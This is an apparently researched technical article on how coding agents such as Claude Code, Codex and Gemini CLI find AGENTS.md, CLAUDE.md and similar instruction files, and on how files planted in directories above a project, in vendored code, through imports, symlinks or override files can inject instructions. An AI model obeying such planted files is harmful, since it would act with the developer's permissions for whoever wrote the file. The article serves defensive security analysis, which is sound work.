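# How Coding Agents Find Their Instruction Files, and How Planted Files Gain Authority

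## Coding agents, instruction files and search paths

A coding agent is a language model that carries out programming tasks by reading and editing files and running commands in a loop. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, all of which can run in a terminal on a developer's own computer. Before starting a task, the agent loads text files that hold standing instructions for the project, such as how to run the tests and which coding conventions to follow. The software finds these files automatically by name, in the directory where the user starts the agent and in directories above and below it.

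This is convenient, but it creates a security problem, because people whose instructions the user doesn't mean to accept can sometimes write to those directories.

### The model and its harness

A language model on its own can only take in and produce text, so it needs other software, which developers call the harness, to open files and run tests. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven harnesses, including those of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. It defines the harness as everything in an agent except the model and divides it into seven parts: the loop, the connection to the model, tools, memory and context management, safety and permission checks, coordination of multiple agents, and support for extensions. The harnesses range in size from about 100 lines of Python to around a million lines for the largest commercial ones.

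The harness sends the model a long piece of text, called the context. The model replies with a request, such as to open a file or run a command. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the context and sends the whole context back. This loop continues until the model makes no more requests, or until the user or a preset limit stops it.

Information about a particular project can reach the model only through this context, so the choice of what to include matters. The harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied make that choice by fairly simple means, using text search, file name patterns and Markdown files that the harness discovers automatically. None of them uses vector embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) to pick out relevant code. Finding guidance by file name is thus ordinary practice among coding agents.

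### From starting the program to the first model call

Suppose a developer, Ana, opens a terminal in her project directory and types `codex`. The operating system starts the harness in that directory, as a process that belongs to Ana. The harness reads its settings, identifies the project and searches for instruction files. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex reads these files before it does any work and assembles them once per run. The harness then builds the first message to the model from the vendor's general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the text of the instruction files and Ana's request, which is the only part she typed.

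*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) explains that in most harnesses, the text from instruction files stays in the context for as long as the agent's loop runs. A single line in such a file can therefore affect every later step of a session.

An agent's permissions determine what it can do with its instructions. On ordinary operating systems, a program runs with the permissions of the user who started it, and so does any program it starts. When the model requests a command, the harness runs it as Ana, and the operating system treats it the same as a command she typed. Unless something else restricts it, the command can read her private keys, change files in her other projects or publish code with her saved passwords.

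Harnesses often restrict the commands an agent can run. A harness may ask the user before it runs a command, refuse certain commands, or run commands in a sandbox, where the operating system limits access to files and the network. These controls vary widely between products. Barbaste and colleagues found that the smallest harness, Mini-SWE-Agent, limits only cost and the number of steps. Codex combines fixed rules, a language model that reviews requests for approval, and sandboxes for three operating systems. Some agents run on a vendor's servers, where they have the permissions of the remote machine and of any accounts the user has connected to it.

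### What an instruction file contains

An instruction file is a text file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that the harness loads as guidance without a request from the user. Most are in Markdown, which is plain text with simple marks for headings and lists. A harmless one for a small web shop might look like this:

```
# AGENTS.md

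## Tests
- Run `npm test` after any change under `src/`.

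## Style
- Indent with two spaces.
- Keep customer-facing text in `locales/`.

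## Build
- Do not edit `dist/` by hand. The build overwrites it.
```

On the AGENTS.md website, the format's maintainers compare it to a README, the file that introduces a project to human readers. They require no particular headings or fields. They also say that an agent will try to run the tests listed in the file and fix whatever fails. So in a typical session, the `npm test` line above leads the agent to run that command under Ana's account.

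The agent may not always follow an instruction file, though. Anthropic describes the content of CLAUDE.md as context for the model and recommends other mechanisms, which the harness enforces, for anything that must always happen. Neither a team that bans edits to `dist/` nor an attacker who plants a malicious line can be sure that the agent will comply, but an attacker who reaches many users does not need every attempt to work.

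Many agents have a command, usually `/init`, that has the agent inspect the project and draft an instruction file. Dos Santos and colleagues list six common faults in instruction files, and one is a draft of this kind that nobody reviewed or updated afterwards. Developers who don't review their own agent's draft are probably no more careful with a file that arrived some other way.

### Origin and adoption of the file names

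AGENTS.md started with Codex. OpenAI (2025) says that Codex needed a predictable place to find a project's conventions, build steps and testing requirements, and that the company released the format in August 2025. The Agentic AI Foundation's *AGENTS.md* project page dates the first commit (the first recorded version of the project's files) to 19 August. The format's website credits the makers of Amp, Jules, Cursor and Factory as well as the Codex team.

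On 9 December 2025 OpenAI announced that it was giving the format to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now maintains it. OpenAI, Anthropic and the payments company Block founded the foundation under the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that also looks after the Linux kernel. One stated aim was to prevent any single company from controlling the format.

Anthropic named its instruction file CLAUDE.md and Google chose GEMINI.md, while several code editors adopted rule directories, which hold several short files instead of one long one. GitHub's Copilot coding agent accepts nearly all the common names, as GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2025) explains.

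| Agent | Instruction files for a project |
|---|---|
| Codex | `AGENTS.md` |
| Claude Code | `CLAUDE.md` and the files in `.claude/rules/`; `AGENTS.md` by default only where no `CLAUDE.md` applies |
| Gemini CLI | `GEMINI.md`; `AGENTS.md` if the user changes a setting |
| GitHub Copilot coding agent | `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md`, `GEMINI.md`, `.github/copilot-instructions.md` and the files in `.github/instructions/` |
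| Cursor | `AGENTS.md` and the files in `.cursor/rules/` |

Google also offers an app called Antigravity, which has project rules and its own command-line tool (Copes, 2026, *The complete guide to Google Antigravity*).

Claude Code was the main exception to the shared name until 18 September 2026, when Anthropic (2026) added support for AGENTS.md in projects that have no CLAUDE.md. Developers no longer need to keep two copies of the same text, and a single file, regardless of who wrote it, can now reach the users of almost every major coding agent.

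The most recent adoption figures come from an October 2026 census, *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026). Of 22,854 popular and active open-source repositories, 6,006 (26.3%) had an AGENTS.md, a CLAUDE.md or both in their top directory. Among the 89 repositories with the most stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, the share was 59.6%. Counting other instruction file formats raises the overall share only to 29.1%, so most repositories with instruction files use at least one of these two names.

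New adopters have shifted from CLAUDE.md toward AGENTS.md. From January to August 2025, 73.7% of them started with CLAUDE.md, compared with only 17.1% since May 2026. In the census, 2,388 repositories had both files, and in 1,540 of them CLAUDE.md only pointed to AGENTS.md. The census leaves out less popular projects and private company code. OpenAI's broader count of open-source projects with an AGENTS.md had passed 60,000 by December 2025.

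### Where the files sit

The location of an instruction file matters as much as its name. Ana's computer might contain the following directories:

```
/home/ana/work/
└── shop/                 contains .git
    ├── AGENTS.md
    ├── services/
    │   ├── payments/     Ana starts the agent here
    │   └── search/
    └── vendor/           code copied from other projects
```

The working directory is the one from which Ana starts the agent, here `payments`. The project root is the directory that the harness treats as the top of the project, usually the one containing `.git`, where the version-control program Git keeps the project's history. Here it is `shop`. A parent directory is the one directly above another, as `work` is for `shop`. A subdirectory is inside another directory, as `vendor` is inside `shop`.

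Many companies keep large numbers of programs in a single repository, called a monorepo. Different teams maintain different parts of it, and each may want its own instructions, which is largely why harnesses search several directories instead of reading one file at the top. The maintainers of AGENTS.md recommend a separate file for each package in a monorepo, and they counted 88 AGENTS.md files in OpenAI's main repository. Harnesses differ in how far they search. Claude Code, for example, also loads CLAUDE.md files from directories above the project root, such as `/home/ana/work/`.

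### Message roles and prompt injection

Each message sent to the model has a role, which marks its text as coming from the system, the developer, the user or a tool. The role signals how far the model should obey the text. Claude Code puts the content of CLAUDE.md in a user message, so it has the same role as what the user types.

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. A typical example is a web page with a hidden sentence telling any visiting agent to send off the user's files. The attack is possible because a model receives both instructions and data as text and can mistake one for the other. That mistake may be easier to cause with an instruction file than with a web page, because the harness has already presented the file's text as guidance.

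### Search paths

Operating systems had a similar problem long before language models existed. When Ana types `git` in a terminal, she does not say where on the disk the program is. The shell, the program that interprets her commands, looks for a file called `git` in each directory on a list called the search path, and runs the first one it finds. On a Linux computer, the list might be `/usr/local/bin`, `/usr/bin` and `/bin`, in that order.

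This is safe as long as only administrators can write to the directories on the list. But some users used to put a dot, which stands for the current directory, at the front of the list. If a user named Ana does this on a shared computer, another user can leave a harmful program called `ls`, the name of the everyday command for listing files, in `/tmp`, where everyone may create files. When Ana moves to `/tmp` and types `ls`, her shell finds the other user's program first and runs it with her permissions.

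Security engineers call this flaw an untrusted search path. It arises when a privileged program looks for a file it needs in a directory that less trusted parties can write to. Ana's shell counts as privileged here, even without administrator rights, because it has more power over her files than the other user has. An attacker only needs to create a file with the right name in a place that the program searches before it reaches the genuine one, or where no genuine one exists. The attacker doesn't have to break into anything or alter the program.

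Coding agents can have this problem in its original form, because a harness also starts ordinary programs such as Git. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic changed how Claude Code finds these programs on Windows, so that it skips search path entries that depend on the current directory, such as the dot, and entries that lead to a network share.

Like the shell, a coding agent runs with Ana's permissions, looks for a file by name in a series of directories, and uses what it finds. The file contains sentences for a model instead of code for a processor, and the model may ignore them. Still, someone could instruct her agent by putting a file in any of the directories it searches. Ana's colleagues can change the AGENTS.md in `shop`. Strangers wrote the code in `vendor`, along with any instruction files that came with it. On a shared computer, other users may be able to create files in a directory above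 the project, and another agent with fewer permissions may have worked inside the project. Security therefore depends on who can write to the places where the agent looks, which few developers consider before they start one.

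## How an agent finds its instruction files

Coding agents find their instruction files with a simple search. Agents differ in which directory they start from, which direction they search, where they stop and which file names they accept.

Where the agent stops searching matters most for security. If it stops at the project root, its instructions depend on the people who can change the project. If it continues to the top of the filesystem, they also depend on anyone who can create a file in a directory along the way.

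### The upward walk

In simplified form, an upward walk looks like this:

```
function find_upward(start, names, stop):
    found = empty list
    dir = start
    repeat:
        for each name in names:
            if dir contains a file called name:
                add that file to found
        if stop(dir) is true, or dir has no parent:
            return found in reverse order
        dir = parent of dir
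```

Suppose Ana starts an agent in `/home/ana/work/shop/services/payments`. If nothing stops the walk, it visits seven directories: `payments`, `services`, `shop`, `work`, `ana`, `home` and `/`, the top of the filesystem. If it stops at the project root, `shop`, it visits only the first three. The function then reverses the list so that the model reads the most general file first, which matters when two files conflict.

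When a directory has no instruction file, the harness normally skips it without warning. If someone creates a CLAUDE.md in `work` overnight, Ana's next session can include it even though she has changed nothing in her project.

On-demand loading is a second search that runs during the session. It starts from a file the agent has just opened or changed, so the agent's choices affect which instructions it receives. When Ana starts the program, she can't know the full list of instruction files the agent will load.

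### Claude Code

At launch, Claude Code searches the working directory and every directory above it. In each one, it looks for `CLAUDE.md`, `.claude/CLAUDE.md` and `CLAUDE.local.md`, the last of which holds personal notes that a developer keeps out of version control. It also looks in fixed locations for the user's own `~/.claude/CLAUDE.md` (`~` is the user's home directory) and for a file that a company can install for everyone on a machine.

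Claude Code also loads instruction files from subdirectories of the working directory, but only once the agent reads, writes or edits another file in the same subdirectory, according to the October 2026 version of Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. Viewing a file with a shell command such as `cat` counts as reading it. The June 2026 version listed only reading as a trigger.

Claude Code gives the model the full text of a CLAUDE.md it finds at launch if the file is no larger than 4 MiB. When a file loads on demand, a model with a 200,000-token context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) receives only the first 40,000 characters, followed by a note to read the rest.

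Claude Code reads the CLAUDE.md at the project root at launch. When a conversation grows too long, it replaces the conversation with a summary and then reads the file from disk again. If someone has edited the file in the meantime, the new text can reach the model in the middle of a session.

Claude Code has supported AGENTS.md since September. By default, it reads AGENTS.md files only if it finds none of its own three file names in the working directory or any directory above it. The user's personal file and the company-wide file don't count. If there are no such files, Claude Code loads every AGENTS.md along the same path, including those above the project root. It also loads one from a subdirectory when the agent opens a file there with its reading tool, unless that subdirectory has its own CLAUDE.md.

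#### Where the walk ends

The sources disagree about how far up the directory tree Claude Code looks. Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) write in *What's in Your Agent's Context?* that Claude Code and Codex both search upward until they reach a project boundary, such as a directory containing `.git`. Anthropic says Claude Code searches every directory above the working directory and orders the files from the filesystem root down.

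The evidence favours Anthropic's account. Its documentation gave the same rule in June and in October 2026, and neither version mentions stopping at `.git`. A table in the paper by Li and colleagues also contradicts their text, because it shows the path ending at the filesystem root for Claude Code and at the Git root for Codex. Their sentence about a project boundary is correct for Codex, and they probably extended it to Claude Code by mistake.

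Their table deserves some weight because they built a tool, CORA, to test which text enters a harness's context. A language model first reads the harness's source code and lists every source of text that might end up there. CORA then places a random string in each source, runs the harness and checks whether the string appears in the request to the model. Across twelve harnesses, it identified 463 sources and confirmed 282; 68 of the confirmed sources were memory or instruction files. The researchers also spent 40 hours listing the sources in Codex and Gemini CLI by hand. CORA had found 28 of the 30 in Codex and 38 of the 42 in Gemini CLI.

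The tested version of Claude Code, 2.1.88, is much older than the versions Anthropic now documents. Still, all the detailed descriptions agree, so a user should assume that a CLAUDE.md in any directory above the project will load.

### Codex

Codex first walks up from the working directory to find the project root, without reading any instruction files on the way. By default, the root is the nearest directory that contains `.git`, as OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* explains. Codex then goes back down from the root to the working directory and takes at most one instruction file from each directory. If it finds no root, it checks only the working directory.

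If Ana starts Codex in a plain folder, such as `/home/ana/downloads/demo`, it therefore does not load instruction files from `downloads` or her home directory unless a directory above `demo` contains a `.git`. In that case, the directory containing `.git` becomes the project root and its AGENTS.md loads. Codex checks only whether something called `.git` exists, and it accepts a file as well as a directory because Git itself uses a file of that name in some nested repositories.

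Nested repositories have the opposite effect. If `vendor/lib` is its own Git repository and Ana starts Codex there, the search ends at `lib`, so the agent gets the library's instructions but not the surrounding project's.

Codex does not load instruction files on demand as Claude Code does. OpenAI states that the search stops at the working directory, so Codex does not automatically load an AGENTS.md in a subdirectory. The model can still open that file with its ordinary tools, but it then receives the text as it would the text of any other file.

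Codex also stops adding project instruction files when their combined length reaches 32 KiB. It starts with the file at the project root, so a very long file there can leave no room for the one closest to Ana's work.

#### How the rule changed

Early versions of Codex loaded only one project file. They looked in the working directory, then at the Git root if they found nothing there, and ignored the directories in between. A change called *read all AGENTS.md up to git root* made Codex combine every AGENTS.md file from the root to the working directory. The developers said they made the change because the documentation already described this behaviour.

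By 22 October 2025, Codex also accepted `AGENTS.override.md`, which it uses in place of an ordinary AGENTS.md. *AGENTS.md Discovery* (2025), a page from the Codex repository, describes its use in the user's own directory.

Later the developers made the root configurable. Users can set `project_root_markers` to a list of names, and Codex then looks for those names instead of `.git`. OpenAI had documented this setting for AGENTS.md before it worked, because the developers had never connected it to the search for instruction files. *Honor project_root_markers when discovering AGENTS.md* fixed this. One of its tests puts a marker called `.codex-root` in a parent directory and a `.git` in the directory below. With `.codex-root` configured as a marker, Codex loads the AGENTS.md files from both directories.

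A company can use this to share one file among several repositories, but it must then trust anyone who can write to the parent directory. An empty list instead limits Codex to the working directory.

Codex ignores any settings file that comes with the project when determining which markers identify the project root. Otherwise, a repository's settings file could move the root upward and cause Codex to load files from elsewhere on the user's disk.

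OpenAI's documentation twice described a search that the program did not perform. An agent's documentation is good evidence of what the vendor intends, but only the source code or a test can show what a particular version does.

### Gemini CLI

Google has largely replaced Gemini CLI with its newer Antigravity CLI. It announced the move in May 2026, according to Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI Into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026). Gemini CLI stopped serving individual users on 18 June, according to Real Python's *Google Antigravity*. Enterprise customers and people with their own API keys can still use it. The rules below may not hold for Antigravity CLI.

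Google's *Provide context with GEMINI.md files* describes how Gemini CLI finds instruction files in three stages. It first loads the user's own `~/.gemini/GEMINI.md`. It then searches the working directory, any other workspace directories the user has added, and the parent directories of each. Finally, whenever a tool accesses a file or directory during the session, Gemini CLI looks for a GEMINI.md there and in the directories above, up to a root that the user has trusted.

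Google doesn't say where the search through the parent directories ends, but Li and colleagues give the Git root as the limit. Gemini CLI searches separately for `.env` files, which hold settings such as passwords for online services. According to Google's *Gemini CLI configuration*, that search ends when it finds a `.env` file or reaches the project root or the home directory.

Li and colleagues also found that Gemini CLI searched downward at launch. The version they tested, 0.39.0-nightly, went through the subdirectories level by level and loaded each GEMINI.md it found, stopping after 200 directories. This search covers all of a small project, including sample code and build output, but in a large project it may stop before reaching a file several levels down.

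Google's current description doesn't mention such a scan at launch. Barbaste and colleagues, who studied the July 2026 release, also say that subdirectory files load through tool output. Google may have dropped the scan. Li and colleagues report that new versions of Gemini CLI address some of the problems they found. A nested file can still load, but under the current rule the agent must first access something near it.

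### Other agents

For most other agents, the source code is the best evidence. Barbaste and colleagues compared the July 2026 versions of eight harnesses they studied with versions from three months earlier, and found that vendors had begun to copy each other's features outright in that time. On-demand loading may be spreading in the same way. Mistral Vibe at first loaded only a user-level AGENTS.md and one at the top of the project. Since version 2.19, it has also loaded nested AGENTS.md files when the agent reads something beneath them.

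OpenCode, an open-source agent, searches up the directory tree for `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md` and `CONTEXT.md`, in that order. It uses the first of these names that it finds and ignores the others. According to Li and colleagues, the search ends at the Git root. Like Mistral Vibe, OpenCode also adds a nested `AGENTS.md` when the agent reads a file under the same directory.

Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, follows almost the same path as Codex at launch. Inside a Git repository, it loads each AGENTS.md from the Git root to the working directory. Outside a repository, it checks only the working directory. Nous Research's *Context Files* justifies this as a security measure, so that an AGENTS.md planted in `/tmp` or the home directory does not affect unrelated sessions. Of the vendors discussed here, only Nous Research presents the limit of its search as a defence.

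Hermes Agent's search is less restricted once the session is under way. After each tool call, it extracts file paths from the request and checks each path's directory and up to five directories above it. The only earlier stopping point Nous Research mentions is a directory the agent has already visited. If the agent opens a file in `/tmp/build`, this second search might therefore find the AGENTS.md in `/tmp` that the first search avoids. Hermes Agent scans every such file for typical attack phrases and blocks any that match.

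GitHub's Copilot coding agent works on a repository in the background. It accepts an AGENTS.md file at the top of the repository and nested ones that apply to parts of the project. GitHub did not explain in its announcement when the nested files load.

| Agent | Names in a directory | Working directory and above | Below the working directory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `CLAUDE.md`, `.claude/CLAUDE.md` and `CLAUDE.local.md`; `AGENTS.md` if there are none of these | Every directory up to the filesystem root | When the agent reads or changes a file there |
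| Codex | First of `AGENTS.override.md`, `AGENTS.md` and any names the user adds | Up to the project root; without one, the working directory only | No automatic loading |
| Gemini CLI | `GEMINI.md`, or names the user sets | Up to the Git root | When a tool accesses a file or directory there; version 0.39.0-nightly also searched up to 200 directories at launch |
| OpenCode | First of `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md` and `CONTEXT.md` | Up to the Git root | `AGENTS.md`, when the agent reads a file beneath it |
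| Hermes Agent | `AGENTS.md`, unless the project has a file that ranks higher, such as `.hermes.md` | Up to the Git root; without one, the working directory only | When a tool call mentions a path there |
| Mistral Vibe | `AGENTS.md` | The top of the project | When the agent reads a file beneath it |
| GitHub Copilot coding agent | `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md`, `GEMINI.md` and files in `.github` | The top of the repository | Nested `AGENTS.md` files apply to their part of the project |

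Claude Code is the only agent in the table that routinely loads instruction files from directories above the repository. Loading them from subdirectories is common, and Codex is the clearest exception.

### What widens the search

An agent can also load instructions from outside the directories it walks, because an instruction file can bring in text from elsewhere and users can extend the search through their settings.

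#### Imports

In a CLAUDE.md, an `@` followed by a path makes the harness insert the file at that path. For example, the line `@docs/git-instructions.md` adds that document to the context along with the CLAUDE.md. The imported file can import another, and Claude Code follows these imports for up to four steps. Gemini CLI, the open-source agent Goose, and Alibaba's Qwen Code have the same syntax. Qwen Code follows up to five steps.

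Li and colleagues point out that an attacker who can add one import line to an existing instruction file can load the contents of many others. A reviewer who sees the new line must also read the imported file, and reread it whenever it changes.

Claude Code asks for approval before it imports a file from outside the working directory into a project's instructions. The first time this happens in a project, it lists the files, and if the user declines, the imports stay off. The boundary is the working directory, not the project root, so if Ana starts in `shop/api`, a file in `shop/docs` needs approval but one in `shop/api/vendor` does not. Claude Code normally loads the imports in a user's personal CLAUDE.md without asking, on the assumption that the user wrote the file.

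#### Symbolic links

A symbolic link is a directory entry that points to a file or directory elsewhere. A link can make a file appear in a directory the agent searches while its contents are stored in another place, where different people may be able to edit them. Codex accepts a link in place of an AGENTS.md. It also resolves any links in the working directory's path before it starts searching, so it searches the directories above the real location, not those above the link.

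Anthropic tightened how Claude Code handles links during 2026. In June, Claude Code routinely followed links in a project's rule directory. By October, it required approval for links to targets outside the working directory, as it does for external imports. It also refuses to follow a linked rule file or CLAUDE.md to a network location, because even looking up the address can contact another computer.

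#### Rule directories

Claude Code finds Markdown rule files in a project's `.claude/rules/` directory and all its subdirectories. A rule loads at launch unless it lists path patterns, in which case it loads only when the agent works with a matching file. If the list contains a syntax error, Claude Code ignores the list and loads the rule as if it applied everywhere.

Rule directories in parent folders can also supply instructions. Anthropic's example of how to exclude unwanted instructions includes one such directory. A person who checks only for files called CLAUDE.md can therefore miss the instructions there.

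#### Extra directories and names

Users can give an agent access to directories outside the one where they started it. Claude Code does this with the `--add-dir` option, but it doesn't load instruction files from the added directories unless the user also sets a variable. Gemini CLI also lets users list extra directories, and a separate setting controls whether it loads context files from them. Google says Gemini CLI searches the workspace directories and their parents, so adding one directory may add several more to the search.

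Codex and Gemini CLI also let users choose the file names. A team that already keeps its conventions in `TEAM_GUIDE.md` can add that name to Codex's list, and Codex will use the file in any directory that has no AGENTS.md. But people who edit a team guide may not know that an agent treats it as instructions, and a reviewer is less likely to check it with that in mind.

Codex reads the user's personal instruction files from `~/.codex` unless the variable `CODEX_HOME` names another directory. One of OpenAI's examples sets it to a `.codex` directory inside the current project, for use by an automated account. Anyone who can change the project directory can then also change what Codex treats as the user's own guidance. Unlike the other agents here, OpenCode also accepts instruction files from web addresses, so the people who write them don't need access to the disk.

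### An example

The following tree is on a server that several people share. Each of three directories contains all three common file names:

```
/work/
├── AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md, GEMINI.md
└── shop/                      contains .git
    ├── AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md, GEMINI.md
    └── api/                   Ana starts the agent here
        └── vendor/
            └── lib/
                └── AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md, GEMINI.md
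```

Ana uses the default settings and has no personal instruction files. She starts each agent in `/work/shop/api` and later asks it to fix a bug involving the code in `lib`.

| Agent | At launch | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `/work/CLAUDE.md` and `/work/shop/CLAUDE.md` | The `CLAUDE.md` in `lib`, once the agent reads or changes another file there |
| Codex | `/work/shop/AGENTS.md` | Nothing |
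| Gemini CLI | `/work/shop/GEMINI.md`; in version 0.39.0-nightly also the file in `lib` | The `GEMINI.md` in `lib`, once a tool accesses that directory |

Claude Code can take instructions here from anyone who can write to `/work`, from the shop's own developers and from the people who wrote the library. Codex's automatic search finds only the developers' instructions.

This result depends on the tree and on where Ana starts the agent. If someone deletes the `.git` in `shop`, Codex no longer finds a project root, and it loads nothing because `api` has no file of its own. Claude Code still loads the same files. If Ana starts in `/work` instead, Codex loads `/work/AGENTS.md`, since it always checks the working directory. If she starts in `lib`, both agents load the library's file at launch.

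If the team deletes every CLAUDE.md and relies on AGENTS.md for all its tools, Claude Code loads the AGENTS.md files from both `/work` and `shop`, while Codex still ignores the one in `/work`. If a colleague then creates a CLAUDE.md in `/work`, Claude Code reads that file and none of the AGENTS.md files. Ana's Claude Code sessions then no longer include the instructions from `shop`, even though no one has changed her project.

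### Checking which files loaded

Because so many details affect which files load, it helps to check what an agent has loaded. In Claude Code, the command `/context` lists the files loaded at launch. Files from subdirectories don't appear in that list, but the terminal prints the path of each one when it loads. To keep a permanent record, users can set up a hook, a command that the harness runs at a fixed point, to log each file and why it loaded. Gemini CLI shows the number of loaded files at the bottom of the screen and prints their full text with `/memory show`.

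OpenAI suggests asking Codex to list its instruction sources. This is quick, but a planted file could try to influence the answer. OpenAI also points users to the session logs under `~/.codex`, which are the safer place to check.

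## Which instruction wins when several files are found

Suppose the AGENTS.md in `shop` has the line "Run `npm test` after every change", and the one in `services/payments` has "Use `make test-payments` instead of `npm test`". Ana starts an agent in `payments`. Whether the payments rule wins depends on three separate things, all called precedence. Most developers would expect it to win because it is nearer to the work, and vendors often describe their products that way.

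Selection determines which files the harness loads, and text from the other files never reaches the model. Order is the sequence in which the loaded files appear in the context. Obedience refers to which instruction the model follows when two conflict and both are in the context.

A harness's code selects and orders the instruction files, so anyone can check both steps in the text it sends to the model. When the files conflict, the model may follow one file in one run and a different one in the next. The harness can therefore guarantee that the nearest file wins only by leaving the others out. If it loads more than one, it can put the nearest last, but it can't ensure that the model follows that file over the others.

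### Selection

Early versions of Codex loaded only one project file and looked in the working directory first, so the nearest file won. Current versions choose between files only within the same directory, where `AGENTS.override.md` takes precedence over `AGENTS.md`.

An `AGENTS.override.md` file replaces only the AGENTS.md in the same directory. In OpenAI's example, `services/payments` contains both files, so Codex ignores the AGENTS.md there but still loads the one at the project root. OpenAI also suggests using an override in the user's own `~/.codex` directory for temporary changes. Removing the override restores the user's usual instructions.

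In `~/.codex`, Codex takes the first file that isn't empty. For project directories, OpenAI says only that Codex skips empty files, so it is unclear whether an empty override file would still hide the AGENTS.md next to it. If it does, someone could keep Codex from reading a team's rules by adding an empty file.

Other agents choose between names that belong to different products. Hermes Agent prefers its own `HERMES.md`. Li and colleagues found that if the working directory contains one, the agent skips the AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files there and in the directories above. Pi-mono, another open-source agent, prefers AGENTS.md to CLAUDE.md, as OpenCode does. The agent in the code editor Zed uses the first match in a list of nine names, with `.rules` first, AGENTS.md seventh and CLAUDE.md eighth. Names from older editors, such as `.cursorrules`, rank above both, so a forgotten file from a tool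 the team no longer uses can keep the agent from reading the team's current instructions.

When Claude Code finds both its own instruction files and AGENTS.md, it reads only its own by default. This can surprise users, because even a private `CLAUDE.local.md` counts as one of its own. If Ana adds one to a project that relies on AGENTS.md, perhaps to note the address of her test server, Claude Code stops reading the team's AGENTS.md in her sessions. She can change a setting to make it read both. Claude Code ignores this setting in a project's own settings files, so a repository can't change the choice for her.

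| Agent | If this file exists | The agent does not load |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | `AGENTS.override.md` | The `AGENTS.md` in the same directory |
| Claude Code (default) | `CLAUDE.md`, `.claude/CLAUDE.md` or `CLAUDE.local.md` in the working directory or above | Any `AGENTS.md` |
| Hermes Agent | `HERMES.md` in the working directory | `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md`, there and above |
| OpenCode | `AGENTS.md` | `CLAUDE.md` and `CONTEXT.md` |
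| Pi-mono | `AGENTS.md` | `CLAUDE.md` |
| Zed | `.rules` | The other eight names on its list |

These lists differ. Claude Code never reads `AGENTS.override.md`, for example, so in a directory that has both that file and an ordinary `AGENTS.md`, Codex uses the override and Claude Code uses `AGENTS.md`. Two colleagues using different agents can therefore get contradictory rules from the same commit.

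Claude Code also skips instruction files whose paths are listed in the `claudeMdExcludes` setting. This helps in a monorepo where other teams' files would otherwise load. A project's settings file can contain such a list, and Claude Code merges the lists from all settings files. Only the company-wide file can't be excluded. This suggests that a repository's settings could exclude a CLAUDE.md that Ana keeps in `work`, above the project.

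### Order

Claude Code joins all the files it has selected, from the broadest to the most specific. For a session in `payments` on Linux, the order is:

1. the company-wide file, `/etc/claude-code/CLAUDE.md`
2. Ana's personal file, `~/.claude/CLAUDE.md`
3. the files from the top of the filesystem down to `payments`, with each `CLAUDE.local.md` after the CLAUDE.md in the same directory

A file that loads on demand enters the context during the session, so it comes after all of these and after Ana's request. If the agent opens something in `vendor`, a CLAUDE.md written by strangers may be the most recent guidance in the context.

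Codex joins the files with blank lines between them, starting with the user's personal file and then going from the project root down to the working directory. OpenAI says that closer files "override earlier guidance because they appear later in the combined prompt", but appearing later doesn't guarantee that the model will follow them. OpenAI doesn't mention any label showing the model which directory each file came from. Without one, the model would have to infer from the wording which of two conflicting rules applies to the `payments` directory.

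If two Codex settings files define the same key, OpenAI says Codex uses the value from the file closest to the working directory. It discards the other value because each key can have only one. Conflicting instructions in two instruction files don't override each other in this way, because both stay in the context.

Anthropic has dropped a similar claim. In June 2026, it wrote that user-level rules load before project rules, "giving project rules higher priority". It now gives the same loading order but adds that neither set overrides the other and that Claude may follow either one. More generally, Anthropic warns that when instructions contradict each other, Claude "may pick one arbitrarily".

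According to the AGENTS.md website, the AGENTS.md closest to the edited file wins, and the user's explicit prompts override everything. The format is plain Markdown, so it can't enforce either rule. Codex also measures closeness from the working directory, not the edited file. If Ana starts Codex in `shop` and asks for a change in `payments`, Codex doesn't automatically load the AGENTS.md in `payments`, so that file can't take precedence unless the model happens to open it.

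Even if models always followed the nearest file, that rule would not be safe for every kind of instruction. It works for choosing a test command, because the payments team knows its own tests best. But it also lets whoever can write deepest in the directory tree override the other files, and that may be the author of a copied library. Zed carries a similar risk, since its project instructions override the user's personal ones when they conflict. If Ana has a personal rule such as "never publish without asking me", a conflicting instruction in a repository she downloaded an hour ago would override it.

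A company also can't be sure that the model will follow its company-wide CLAUDE.md. A developer can't use `claudeMdExcludes` to remove the file, although it doesn't load if the developer turns off all CLAUDE.md files for a session. When the file does load, it still comes first in the order, and the model may follow something else. Anthropic recommends managed settings, which the harness enforces, for anything a company needs to be certain of. In his *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, Soldani (2026) likewise separates instructions, which are advisory, from permissions, sandboxes and operating-system isolation, which are enforced. He considers confusion between these layers the most common cause of loss of control.

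### The size limit in Codex

By default, Codex limits project instruction files to a combined 32 KiB. It adds the file nearest to the work last, so that file is the most likely to be cut, even though it is supposed to override the others.

A kibibyte is 1,024 bytes, so the limit is 32 × 1,024 = 32,768 bytes. Suppose `shop`, `services` and `payments` each have an AGENTS.md, with sizes of 30,000, 2,000 and 4,000 bytes. Ignoring the blank lines between them, the sum works out as follows:

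| File | Size in bytes | Bytes loaded | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|
| `shop/AGENTS.md` | 30,000 | 30,000 | 2,768 |
| `services/AGENTS.md` | 2,000 | 2,000 | 768 |
| `payments/AGENTS.md` | 4,000 | 768 | 0 |

The last row assumes that Codex truncates a file that crosses the limit instead of dropping it whole. OpenAI's wording on this is inconsistent. In one place, OpenAI says that Codex "stops adding files" when the combined size reaches the limit, which could mean either. Elsewhere, it lists truncated instructions as a common problem and says that a higher limit allows more guidance "before truncation". Most likely, Codex truncates the file that crosses the limit and leaves out any that follow, which would fit both statements.

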